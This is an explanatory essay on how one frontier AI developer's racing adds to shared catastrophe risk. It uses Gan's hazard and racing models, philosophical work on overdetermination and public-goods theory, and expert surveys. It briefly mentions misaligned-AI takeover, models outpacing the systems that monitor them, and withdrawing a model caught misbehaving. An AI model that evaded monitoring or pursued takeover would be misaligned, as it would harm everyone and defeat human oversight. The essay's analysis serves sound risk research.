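# How much one AI developer's racing adds to shared catastrophe risk

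## What one developer adds to a risk that several create

Between three and ten companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, depending on how capable a system must be to count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known of these frontier developers. These companies compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, and the one that ends up ahead can expect most of the profit.

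Some of the people who run these companies also believe that AI could end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects their statements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the probability of a catastrophe for all of human civilization at 10 to 25%. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, regards AI as a fundamental risk to civilization and has indicated that he is racing because the race would happen even without him.

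Musk's reason rests on the claim that one more developer adds little to a danger the others already create. This is true only in some circumstances, depending on how the dangers from several developers combine. The claim matters because developers share the losses from a catastrophe but compete for the gains from being ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model on this difference. In the model, a catastrophe at any one developer destroys every developer's stake, meaning whatever each would lose if a catastrophe happened. The prize is the extra gain for the developer that ends up ahead, and it rewards arriving early.

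### The basic terms

Economists call this kind of harm a public bad because it falls on everyone, whoever caused it, and nobody can opt out. Smog is the usual example. A driver's exhaust spreads through the city's air, and people who own no car breathe it too.

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the one who decides. A factory whose smoke dirties the neighbors' laundry, for example, has no financial reason to count that damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 experts, says that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the safety benefits go to society at large. But an AI catastrophe would also hit the developers, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out, whereas the factory's smoke may never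 reach its owner's laundry. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to be careful, but not a strong enough one. Suppose that three developers are worth $500 billion each and that one of them speeds up in a way that adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. Its own expected loss is $5 billion. Its two rivals' expected losses total $10 billion, and everyone else bears losses that no company's accounts record. The hazard externality is the expected harm to rivals and everyone else, which the developer leaves out of its decision.

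Total risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens, whichever developer causes it. Marginal risk is how much one developer's action changes that total, given what the others do. If total risk is 20% with every developer working, and would be 17% if one stopped while the others continued, that developer's marginal risk is three percentage points.

AI policy often uses "marginal risk" more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the risk that openly releasing a model adds compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models. The report also warns of a "boiling frog" problem. If ten releases each add half a point to the risk left by the one before, a regulator who compares each release only with its predecessor will see ten negligible increases and miss the total increase of about five points.

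Risk also builds up over time. A useful measure of this is the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. The hazard added up over a period is the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's example, the hazard is 1% a month for a year, so the cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. The probability is slightly under 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. Hazards from separate sources can be added together, unlike probabilities. If two developers each run a hazard of 1% a month, their combined cumulative hazard after a year is 0.24, and the probability of catastrophe is about 21%.

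### Separate causes and shared causes

If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all three avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the total risk is 27.1%. If any one of them withdrew, the risk would fall to 19%. Each developer therefore adds 8.1 percentage points to the risk from the other two, regardless of which started first.

A developer with its own risk *p*, added to others whose combined risk is *R*, raises the total by *p*(1 − *R*), which is its own risk multiplied by the chance that the others don't cause a catastrophe. When the risks are small, each developer adds nearly its whole risk. Three developers at 1% each create a total risk of 2.97%, and each contributes 0.98 percentage points. At 50% each, the total is 87.5%, and each contributes only 12.5 points.

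The three marginal risks in the 10% example add up to 24.3 percentage points, but the total risk is 27.1%. No developer's marginal risk includes the remaining 2.8 points, which are the chance that two or more developers would each have caused the catastrophe, so that no single withdrawal would prevent it.

Independence is a strong assumption for companies that train similar networks by similar methods. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites the concern that AI agents built partly on the same components could share vulnerabilities and ways of failing. In the extreme case, the 10% is entirely the chance that the method all three developers use is unsafe, and if it is, any one of them brings about the catastrophe. The total risk is then 10% whether there is one developer or three, so the third adds nothing.

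Between the extremes, suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared method is unsafe, and that each developer also has an independent chance of failure that brings its individual risk to 10%. Three developers then create a total risk of 19.2%, of which the third adds about 4.5 points. Real companies share methods but differ in their security, testing and haste, so they probably fall somewhere between the extremes, though nobody has measured where.

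### A harm that would happen anyway

A developer's contribution can also look small because the total risk is already close to certainty. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of reaching AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of having aligned it by then (made it reliably pursue what its makers intend). The first to reach that level decides the outcome, because an aligned system would prevent a misaligned one from arising later. With one developer, the risk is 80% × 90%, or 72%. With two, the chance that at least one reaches that level rises to 96%, and the risk to 86.4%. With three, the figures are 99.2% and 89.28%. The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, about a tenth of an equal share of the total risk.

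| How the risks combine | One developer | Two | Three | Added by the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% each | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
| Partly shared cause, 10% each | 10% | 14.7% | 19.2% | 4.5 points |
| Entirely shared cause, 10% each | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| First to build decides, 80% likely to get there, 10% likely to be aligned | 72% | 86.4% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

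That result depends mostly on the 80% chance that each developer reaches the deadly level. If the chance were only 20%, the risk with one, two and three developers would be 18%, 32.4% and 43.9%, and the third would add 11.5 points. The calculation also keeps every developer's chance of alignment at 10% however many compete. If a third competitor made all of them hurry and that chance fell to 5%, total risk would be 94.2% and the third would add 7.8 points instead of 2.88.

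Philosophers call the underlying problem overdetermination. An effect is overdetermined when it has more causes than it needs, so removing any one of them would not prevent it. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) discusses two men who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Parfit thinks that, in the morally relevant sense, an act harms someone only if it leaves that person worse off. Neither man has harmed the victim in this sense, although the two of them together plainly have.

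Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, distinguish three versions of a case. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake, and 51 people, including Tom, shovel garden waste into the water until it rises and drowns him. In the first version, Robinson would have lived without Tom's waste. In the second, the waste of the other 50 is enough to drown him. In the third, Tom adds his waste after Robinson has already drowned. Tom clearly has a reason to hold back in the first version, and it is hard to find one in the third, so the dispute is about the second. A sceptic holds that Tom then has no reason to stop, since he gains something and makes nobody worse off. Barry and Øverland do not try to refute this, but they show that the sceptic has trouble explaining a judgement that seems fair. If a rescuer could save Robinson only by imposing heavy burdens on the people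 shovelling, it seems fair to impose more on them than on an uninvolved bystander.

The philosopher John Nolt divided the expected harm from American carbon emissions by the number of Americans, and concluded that the average American is responsible for the death or suffering of two future people. Barry and Øverland reject this method because the average is compatible with the total harm staying exactly the same whatever any one American does. Similarly, a third of 89.28% is an equal division of the blame among the three companies, which may be useful, but it cannot be used to predict what would happen if one of them closed.

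Barry and Øverland stipulate that Tom knows which version of the case he is in, but no AI company knows whether its rivals will cause a catastrophe without it. The factor (1 − *R*) already accounts for this uncertainty. If each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, there is an 81% chance that neither of the other two does, so a developer that excuses itself by saying the harm will happen anyway is wrong about four times out of five. The excuse is much stronger at the risk levels in the 80% example.

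Parfit adds that if the two gunmen agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made the other's shot more likely, and the death was not yet overdetermined when they agreed. Something similar can happen between AI companies without an agreement. If a company and its rivals race because of each other, the company has helped cause the racing that it uses as its baseline. Marginal risk leaves out this contribution because it takes the rivals' conduct as given.

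### When only the first to build matters

In the 80% example every developer was equally careless, so it made no difference who won. The winner matters a great deal when some developers are more careful than others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Choosing more safety slows a competitor down. The risk to the world is the risk taken by the winner, and the losers' precautions do nothing to reduce it.

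Suppose for simplicity that somebody is certain to win. Total risk is then an average of the developers' individual risks, weighted by their chances of winning, and a newcomer changes it by

*w* × (*r* − *r*₀) + *s*

where *w* is the newcomer's chance of winning, *r* the risk if it wins, *r*₀ the average risk of the rivals from whom it takes that chance, and *s* whatever its presence adds by speeding everyone up. Two rivals at 30% each make a total of 30%. A third company joins them as an equal contender, with a risk of 20%. Its chance of winning is one in three and its risk is ten points lower, so the total falls by 3.3 points to 26.7%. On these numbers a safety-minded company does good by racing. But if its entry also adds four points to everyone's risk, including its own, the total is 30.7%, and the world is slightly worse off than before a more careful company arrived. The break-even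 point is an *s* of 3.3.

Under the formula, a small increase in risk from the speed-up can outweigh a modest safety advantage, because an entrant with a one-in-three chance of winning lowers the total risk by only a third of its safety advantage but adds all of the risk from the speed-up. The effect also depends on which rival loses ground to the entrant. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to win and have risks of 20% and 40%, which again average 30%. An entrant with a risk of 25% then takes its one-in-three chance of winning entirely from the safer rival, perhaps because both appeal to the same cautious researchers and customers. The total risk rises to 31.7%, even though the entrant is safer than the average rival and hasn't caused anyone to speed up.

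The size of *s* depends on how strongly competitors react to one another and on how speed affects risk. In Gan's model, the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts lasts 27.7 months with two racing developers and carries a 53% probability of catastrophe. With three, it lasts 18 months and the probability is 75%. Gan assumes that, at any given pace, the danger from the whole industry is the same with two developers as with three. All 22 points therefore come from the faster race, because a third contender means that each company has one more rival to beat and takes account of a smaller share of the hazard. These numbers are illustrative, since Gan takes the 75% from a scenario and fits the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed. Still, if the true increase were even a quarter as large, it would outweigh the 3.3 points that the careful entrant gained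 above.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about direction using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, more of them go into speed. But the paper also finds an exception relevant to the safer entrant: cautious entry by a public project can improve outcomes in some environments. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that such a project could encourage private competitors to be more cautious, which would make *s* negative in the formula. If the 20% entrant led its two rivals to cut their own risk from 30% to 27%, the total would fall to 24.7%. It is much less clear whether a private company out to win the prize could have that effect.

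### Summed, weakest-link and best-shot safety

A distinction that the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in 1983 helps to sort these cases. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what a community's members contribute. Hirshleifer added that it may instead equal the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies all three to the chance that a system fails, using a city's defences as an example. If the strength of the wall depends on everyone's combined work, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, safety depends on the smallest effort. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters, so safety depends on the largest effort.

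Independent AI risks follow the summed rule if they are measured as cumulative hazards. A 10% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105. Three of these add up to 0.316, which gives a combined probability of 1 − e^(−0.316), or 27.1%. Extra care by any developer lowers the sum. Varian finds that under this rule a system becomes more reliable as more people join in. That result does not carry over to AI, because Varian's agents all guard one system, whereas a new AI developer brings a new system that can fail and so adds some hazard, however careful the developer is.

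When the developers' risks all come from the same cause, the weakest-link rule applies, and total risk equals the highest individual risk. Suppose three developers have risks of 5%, 10% and 30% from the same underlying flaw, and more care only means tolerating less of it. Any flaw that causes a catastrophe at a more careful developer would then also cause one at the least careful, so total risk is 30%. The developer at 5% could cut its risk to zero without changing the total. The developer at 30% adds 20 points, because the total would be 10% without it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this possibility as a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

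Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link case with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an islander could build a dyke all the way round his own land and stay dry whatever the neighbours did. This is a good objection to the island example, but it has little force against an AI catastrophe, where no one can build a defence that protects only themselves.

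An advantage of weakest-link goods is that nobody can free ride on the efforts of others, because the lowest contribution determines what everyone gets. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be least under this rule and greatest under best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. But the same rule makes any care above the lowest level wasted, so each participant wants to match the least careful one. By Varian's account of Hirshleifer's results, any common level of effort from zero up to some maximum can be stable.

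The best-shot rule would suit a world in which one success protects everybody and failures do no harm. Three developers who each fail 30% of the time would then leave a total risk of only 2.7%, against 9% for two, so each newcomer would lower the risk. Some arguments for joining the race rely on this reasoning, with the safe system guarding against the rest once it is built. But a failed attempt may itself be the catastrophe, and then another developer's success would protect no one.

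If the first developer to build the AI wins the race, none of the three rules fits exactly, because the risk depends on the care of the fastest developer, who may be the most careful or the least. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) describes mixed cases that come closer, in which every contribution counts but with a different weight. Hirshleifer assigns the weights by ranking contributions from smallest to largest, whereas in a race they depend on speed. The two rankings start to coincide if neglecting safety makes a developer faster, as it does in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. If one developer's win would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and another's 40%, and both are equally likely to win, the total risk is 25%. If carelessness lets the second win four times out of five, the total rises to 34%, more than halfway from 25% to the 40% that the weakest-link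 rule would give.

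## Whether faster development raises total risk

Several of the calculations above rest on the assumption that a faster race is more dangerous. A developer's speed adds to total risk only if that is true, and there are arguments on both sides. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each new level of capability. But it also means more months of exposure to each system along the way, and some of those systems may be dangerous.

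Suppose a developer could either train a much stronger system now, at a cumulative hazard of 0.30, or first spend a year on safety research while its present system poses a hazard of 1% a month. If the research halves the stronger system's hazard, waiting lowers the total to 0.12 + 0.15, or 0.27. If the research removes only a third of that hazard, waiting raises the total to 0.32. Waiting lowers the total only if the research removes more than 40% of the stronger system's hazard.

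### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this trade-off during takeoff, the period from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The model of racing developers described earlier uses the same account of danger.

In this account, danger has two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month the system runs. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in capability, whether the gain takes a week or a year. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that shrinks both hazards from then on, including those of later, stronger systems. The hazard in any month is

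(*h* + *k* × *f*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard of the current system, *k* the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, *f* the speed at which capability rises, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

If safety research yields no useful knowledge, slowing down raises total risk. A developer that halves its speed halves its monthly step hazard but takes twice as many months to make the same progress, so the total step hazard stays the same. The total state hazard doubles because it accumulates for twice as long.

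Gan takes an example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the forecasting group published in August 2026. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from 50% of a developer's computing power ("compute") to 7.7%, which stretches the period to 30 months. If safety research yielded no knowledge, this delay would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A ban on using recent models for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

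### The value of a month

The value of a month, *V*, measures how much one more month of development time lowers cumulative hazard. A *V* of 1% means that an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. In Gan's baseline, three racing developers each put half their compute into capability research, and *V* is 8.3% a month. The extra month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through added exposure.

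The balance shifts if the takeoff period is short. Gan also considers a nine-month takeoff with the same 75% probability of catastrophe. The knowledge gained in a month is then worth 11.0%, almost the same as before, but the exposure subtracts 6.4% because the same risk is spread over half the time, so *V* drops to 4.6%.

*V* is negative whenever exposure adds more risk than knowledge removes. Without safety learning, knowledge removes none, so *V* is negative at every speed in Gan's calibration. *V* can also be negative when researchers are learning. For example, every system might be equally dangerous, with a 2% monthly hazard before any safety knowledge, and training a stronger one might add no risk. Safety research at Gan's baseline rate would then bring the monthly hazard down to about 0.4% after 18 months. Extending development to a nineteenth month would still add that 0.4%, with nothing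 to offset it, because there would be no later, more dangerous system for the new knowledge to protect against. The case for slowing down therefore depends both on the worst dangers lying ahead and on learning something useful before they arrive.

In the baseline they do lie ahead. Capability reaches the halfway mark only after 15 months, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three. This makes an early pause very valuable. Gan calculates the saving from a short pause as

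*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained per month, *A* the cumulative hazard still ahead, and *w* the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month saves 0.117. A pause of 12 months adds enough knowledge to cut the hazard ahead from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018 of exposure, which brings the total to 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe to 40%.

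By the same calculation, from month 15.9 onward, pausing with safety research at its usual level raises total risk, because the current system is already dangerous and little future hazard remains to reduce. Pausing would help until month 16.7 if developers moved their capability researchers' compute to safety, but only until month 14.8 if they stopped safety research as well as capability research and gave all their compute to customers.

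The AI Futures Project nevertheless cares most about slowing down late, when the danger of going too fast is greatest and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Gan tests part of this reasoning by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. Pausing at the start is still best under that assumption. Pausing later is clearly better only if half of the early knowledge also loses its value as systems grow stronger. A pause at the best time, month 9.2, then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

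How developers use the time matters more. Gan compares several rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. A pause that moves compute into safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe in every case, by between 21 and 68 percentage points. A cap on monthly risk slows developers only once the danger is high, and its effect ranges from lowering the probability by 74 points to raising it by 24.

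### One developer's share

Gan divides the industry's hazard equally among the three developers, so one developer that arrives a month earlier adds a third of *V*, or about 2.75%, to cumulative hazard. With total risk at 75%, there is a 25% chance that nothing else causes a catastrophe, so that developer's earlier arrival raises total risk by about 0.7 percentage points. If all three arrived a month earlier, total risk would rise by about two points.

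Gan also runs the model with a total risk of 25%, the probability that the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. *V* then falls to 1.7%, because there is less hazard for an extra month to remove. One developer's month adds 0.57% to cumulative hazard and about 0.4 points to total risk. Total risk is a third of its earlier value, but the developer's addition falls by less than half, because the world is much more likely to survive everything else.

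| Total risk at full speed | Value of a month | One developer's third | Added to total risk by arriving a month earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 2.75% | 0.7 points |
| 25% | 1.7% | 0.57% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.21% | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 0.31% | 0.10% | 0.1 points |

These figures come from an illustrative calibration and are not estimates for any real company. They depend on the length of the takeoff period. At a total risk of 75%, a developer's month adds 0.4 percentage points if the period lasts nine months and 0.9 if it lasts 36 months. The figures hold only for small changes in speed, and only if the other two developers carry on as before.

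Dividing by three also assumes that the developers' dangers are separate. If the weakest-link rule applies instead and each developer starts at 75%, one developer arriving a month earlier would raise the total risk by the full two points. A month's delay by one developer would not lower it, because the other two would still be at 75%.

### The judgements behind the numbers

The AI Futures Project gives its 75% figure only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The same example includes a "safety-case" regime, under which the government caps the risk a company may pose and relies on independent experts to judge how high that risk is. The group thinks this regime could lower the probability of an irreversible AI takeover to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. It estimates that, with three companies, this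 risk amounts to roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Gan treats the whole regime as a 12-month pause and picks the monthly rate at which safety researchers learn so that such a pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. So the model can't be evidence that a year's delay helps this much, since Gan assumed that benefit when picking the rate.

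This estimate may well overstate the benefit of delay, because the regime in the example would also reward companies for choosing safer designs, paying for closer monitoring and withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. If these measures accounted for half of the fall in cumulative hazard, a year's delay alone would lower the risk to about 61%, and a month's pause at the start would save 0.044 instead of 0.117.

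Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives another set of estimates, arranged by how hard the world tries:

- Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work.
- Plan B has one to three years, which the US government secures.
- In Plan C, a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety.
- In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute.
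- Plan E, which the title leaves out, has almost no dedicated effort.

Greenblatt's estimates of the probability of an AI takeover range from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E. They fit the view that more time lowers the risk, but the plans also differ in other ways. His tentative figure for Plan D is about 45%, 30 points below Plan E. Neither of those two plans allows a long delay, so the gap comes mostly from Plan D having people who work on the problem at all.

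In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their answers to three differently worded questions about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The medians were 5% or 10%, and the means were between 14% and 19%. Some of the difference from the 75% is expected, because that figure assumes a full-speed takeoff, while these are overall estimates.

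Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a question adapted from the same survey before the event. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and the question was asked more than two years later, so the two results do not show that expert opinion has changed.

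The survey also asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred pace | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| No change | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

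About 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster. The instruction about all projects removes any worry about falling behind a rival. But researchers who expect AI to cure diseases might want it sooner even if they thought the extra speed would be dangerous. So the answers show that researchers disagreed about whether a slowdown would be good overall, but not how many thought it would make AI safer. The survey answers also date from 2023, when AI was far less capable.

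In the same survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, so some of them must have wanted more safety work without wanting slower progress.

### Whether speed is the main driver

Fist and Khan make a related argument in a 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They were responding to an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research. They agree that companies are making rapid progress toward automating their own research, but are much less sure how much this would speed up AI progress or how much danger it would bring.

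The cited evidence on acceleration is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate. A shortage of data could also slow progress, and skills learned in areas with easily checked answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

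IFP therefore proposes limits on particular research activities that pose severe risks. If a company crossed a limit, the government would encourage it to move people and compute into safety research, society's defenses or wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. IFP also notes that a general slowdown could delay economic growth and new medicines.

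But speed can still be harmful, according to the report. If AI makes it easier to design a dangerous virus, for instance, faster progress leaves less time to prepare vaccines and other countermeasures. Models could also improve faster than the systems that companies use to monitor them. On this view, the danger comes from capabilities getting ahead of defenses, and a developer can narrow the gap by slowing capabilities or improving defenses.

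Gan's model provides a rough comparison between slowing development and making safety research more productive. In Gan's calibration, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47% if all three developers slowed down and finished a year later. It would fall to 32% if they kept going at full speed but learned twice as much from each month of safety research.

Nobody knows how to double the productivity of safety research, but companies can spend more on it. If they raised its share of compute from 5% to 25%, Gan's formula for diminishing returns implies that they would learn about 1.6 times as fast. At an unchanged research speed, the risk would fall to a little under 50%, nearly as low as a year's delay would bring it. This comparison is only as reliable as the assumed learning rate, but it gives some support to the view that speed is one of several causes of danger.

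Better safety research does not necessarily make delay more valuable, either. Researchers learn more each month, but less danger remains for the new knowledge to remove. Near Gan's baseline, these effects almost cancel, and a 10% rise in research productivity lowers *V* by 2%.

### Unused computing power

Another objection is that a slowdown increases risk later, because chipmakers keep producing chips while AI developers hold back. When the restraint ends, the developers can use all of those chips at once. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

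The build-up of compute makes up for part of the time a developer loses by pausing or slowing down. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses for a year comes back with four times as much. A 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months. If the developer instead cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its compute, the takeoff period grows only from 18 months to 22.1.

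This catching up lowers total risk in Gan's model. A 12-month pause at the start, during which safety researchers learn nothing, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, because the first system is not very dangerous. The developer then moves through the more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, which subtracts 0.201. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the later speed removes, and total risk rises.

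This result does little to answer the objection, because Gan assumes that step hazard per unit of capability is the same at any speed. Under that assumption, speed itself adds no danger, which is what the objectors dispute. If the monthly step hazard rose with the square of speed, making the same progress twice as fast would quadruple the monthly hazard but halve the time, so the total would double. Gan accepts that a rapid catch-up could add risk if step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, but no one has measured how step hazard changes with speed.

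A developer does not have to use the stored compute to catch up. After a year's pause, it could follow its original path a year late with only 12.5% of its compute, because the total has quadrupled. Gan considers a developer that spends the pause entirely on safety research and then gives safety all the compute the original path doesn't need. In the calibration, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2%. The developer's customers would get nothing until the takeoff period ended at month 30, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value of its services. The developer would also have to keep most of its compute out of capability research just when using it there could put the developer ahead of its rivals.

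## When racing pays for a single developer

A developer that arrives a month earlier gets its income a month sooner and improves its odds of finishing ahead, but it also raises the chance of losing everything. Going faster is in its interest as long as the gains outweigh the added risk. Gan turns this comparison into a decision rule, using the same account of danger and the same 18-month takeoff period as before, but with several developers who each choose a speed.

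### The decision rule

Each developer picks a share of its compute for capability research and keeps to it for the whole takeoff period. A larger share means an earlier arrival. The developer wants the share that makes this product as large as possible:

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p* × Π)

Here *H* is the cumulative hazard from all developers, so e^(−*H*) is the probability that none of them causes a catastrophe. *T* is the month in which the developer arrives, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less money is worth when it comes a month later. *B* is what the developer will be worth if the world survives, whether or not the developer finishes ahead. Π is the prize, and *p* is the developer's chance of winning it.

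A developer's chance of winning depends on its head start. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* measures how strongly the market rewards being early. Gan uses a *κ* of 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. A developer with a year's lead over two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are tied.

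The baseline has three developers (*N* = 3), a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize three times as large as *B*. The prize's share of the industry's total potential value, *π*, is then one half.

Suppose *B* is $250 billion and the prize is $750 billion. If the three developers are equally likely to win, each has an expected worth of $500 billion. Now suppose one arrives a month earlier than planned and the other two change nothing.

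1. Its income comes a month sooner. This is worth *r*, or 0.25% of $500 billion, which is $1.25 billion.
2. Its chance of winning rises by *κ* × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. That share of the prize is worth $12.5 billion, or 2.5% of the developer's value. The general formula is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.
3. Its speed adds 2.75% to cumulative hazard, a third of the 8.3% that a month is worth when all three developers race. This costs it $13.75 billion.

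The gains and the cost are equal, so the developer has no reason to go faster or slower. Other dangers reduce the chance that any of this money arrives, but they shrink all three sums in the same proportion. An extra month of speed adds more hazard when the research share is larger, so the developer would do better to speed up at a smaller share and slow down at a larger one.

Setting the cost equal to the gains gives *V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *V* is the value of a month. Multiplying by *N* gives

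*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least this high. At baseline the hurdle is 8.3% a month, made up of 0.75% from discounting and 7.5% from the prize.

### What the developer leaves out

The developer is exposed to all of the catastrophe probability it adds, but it doesn't count what its rivals stand to lose. In the dollar example, the developer breaks even on a month that costs its two rivals $40 billion. They lose $27.5 billion from the added hazard and the $12.5 billion in expected prize money that the faster developer gains.

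If a common rule makes all three developers arrive a month earlier, cumulative hazard rises by the full 8.3%. Someone wins the prize either way and no developer's odds improve, so the only gain is earlier income. The hurdle is then *r*, or 0.25% a month. If developers chose separately but the market did not reward speed, each would compare its own third of the hazard with *r*, and the hurdle would be *Nr*, or 0.75%.

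Gan also works out a fourth case, in which developers compete for the prize but each counts its rivals' stakes as its own. The hurdle in this case is 2.75%.

| How developers choose their speed | Hurdle | Per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for the prize, but counting rivals' stakes | *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
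| Separately, with no prize for speed | *Nr* | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Under a common rule | *r* | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximizes the developers' combined value, so even the bottom row leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe. Suppose the public would lose nine times as much as the three developers combined. A racing developer, which counts a third of the industry's losses, would then count only a thirtieth of everybody's. No court could recover the difference afterwards, even without limited liability. Gan also leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner.

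### The prize and the hazard externality

Racing raises total risk by 69 percentage points compared with a common rule. The shares of this increase attributed to the prize and to the hazard externality depend on which is removed first.

Removing the prize first lowers risk from 75% to 12%. Removing the externality, by making developers count one another's stakes, then lowers it to 6%. In this order, the prize accounts for 63 points of the 69-percentage-point drop, or 91%. Removing the externality first lowers risk from 75% to 33%, and removing the prize then lowers it to 6%, so the prize accounts for only 39% of the drop. Gan averages the two shares and gets 65%.

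The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. A racing developer's gain from a month of speed is 2.75% of its value. The externality means the developer counts only one stake in three, which has the same effect as tripling that gain and produces the 8.3% hurdle. Removing the prize leaves only 0.25% to triple, while removing the externality leaves the gain at 2.75% without tripling it. Either change alone therefore removes most of the incentive to race, so whichever comes first accounts for most of the reduction.

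The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. When total risk at full speed is 25%, a month is worth 1.7%, of which discounting and the externality alone account for 0.75%. The prize then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, or 44% on average. The gap is also smaller, because a common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%.

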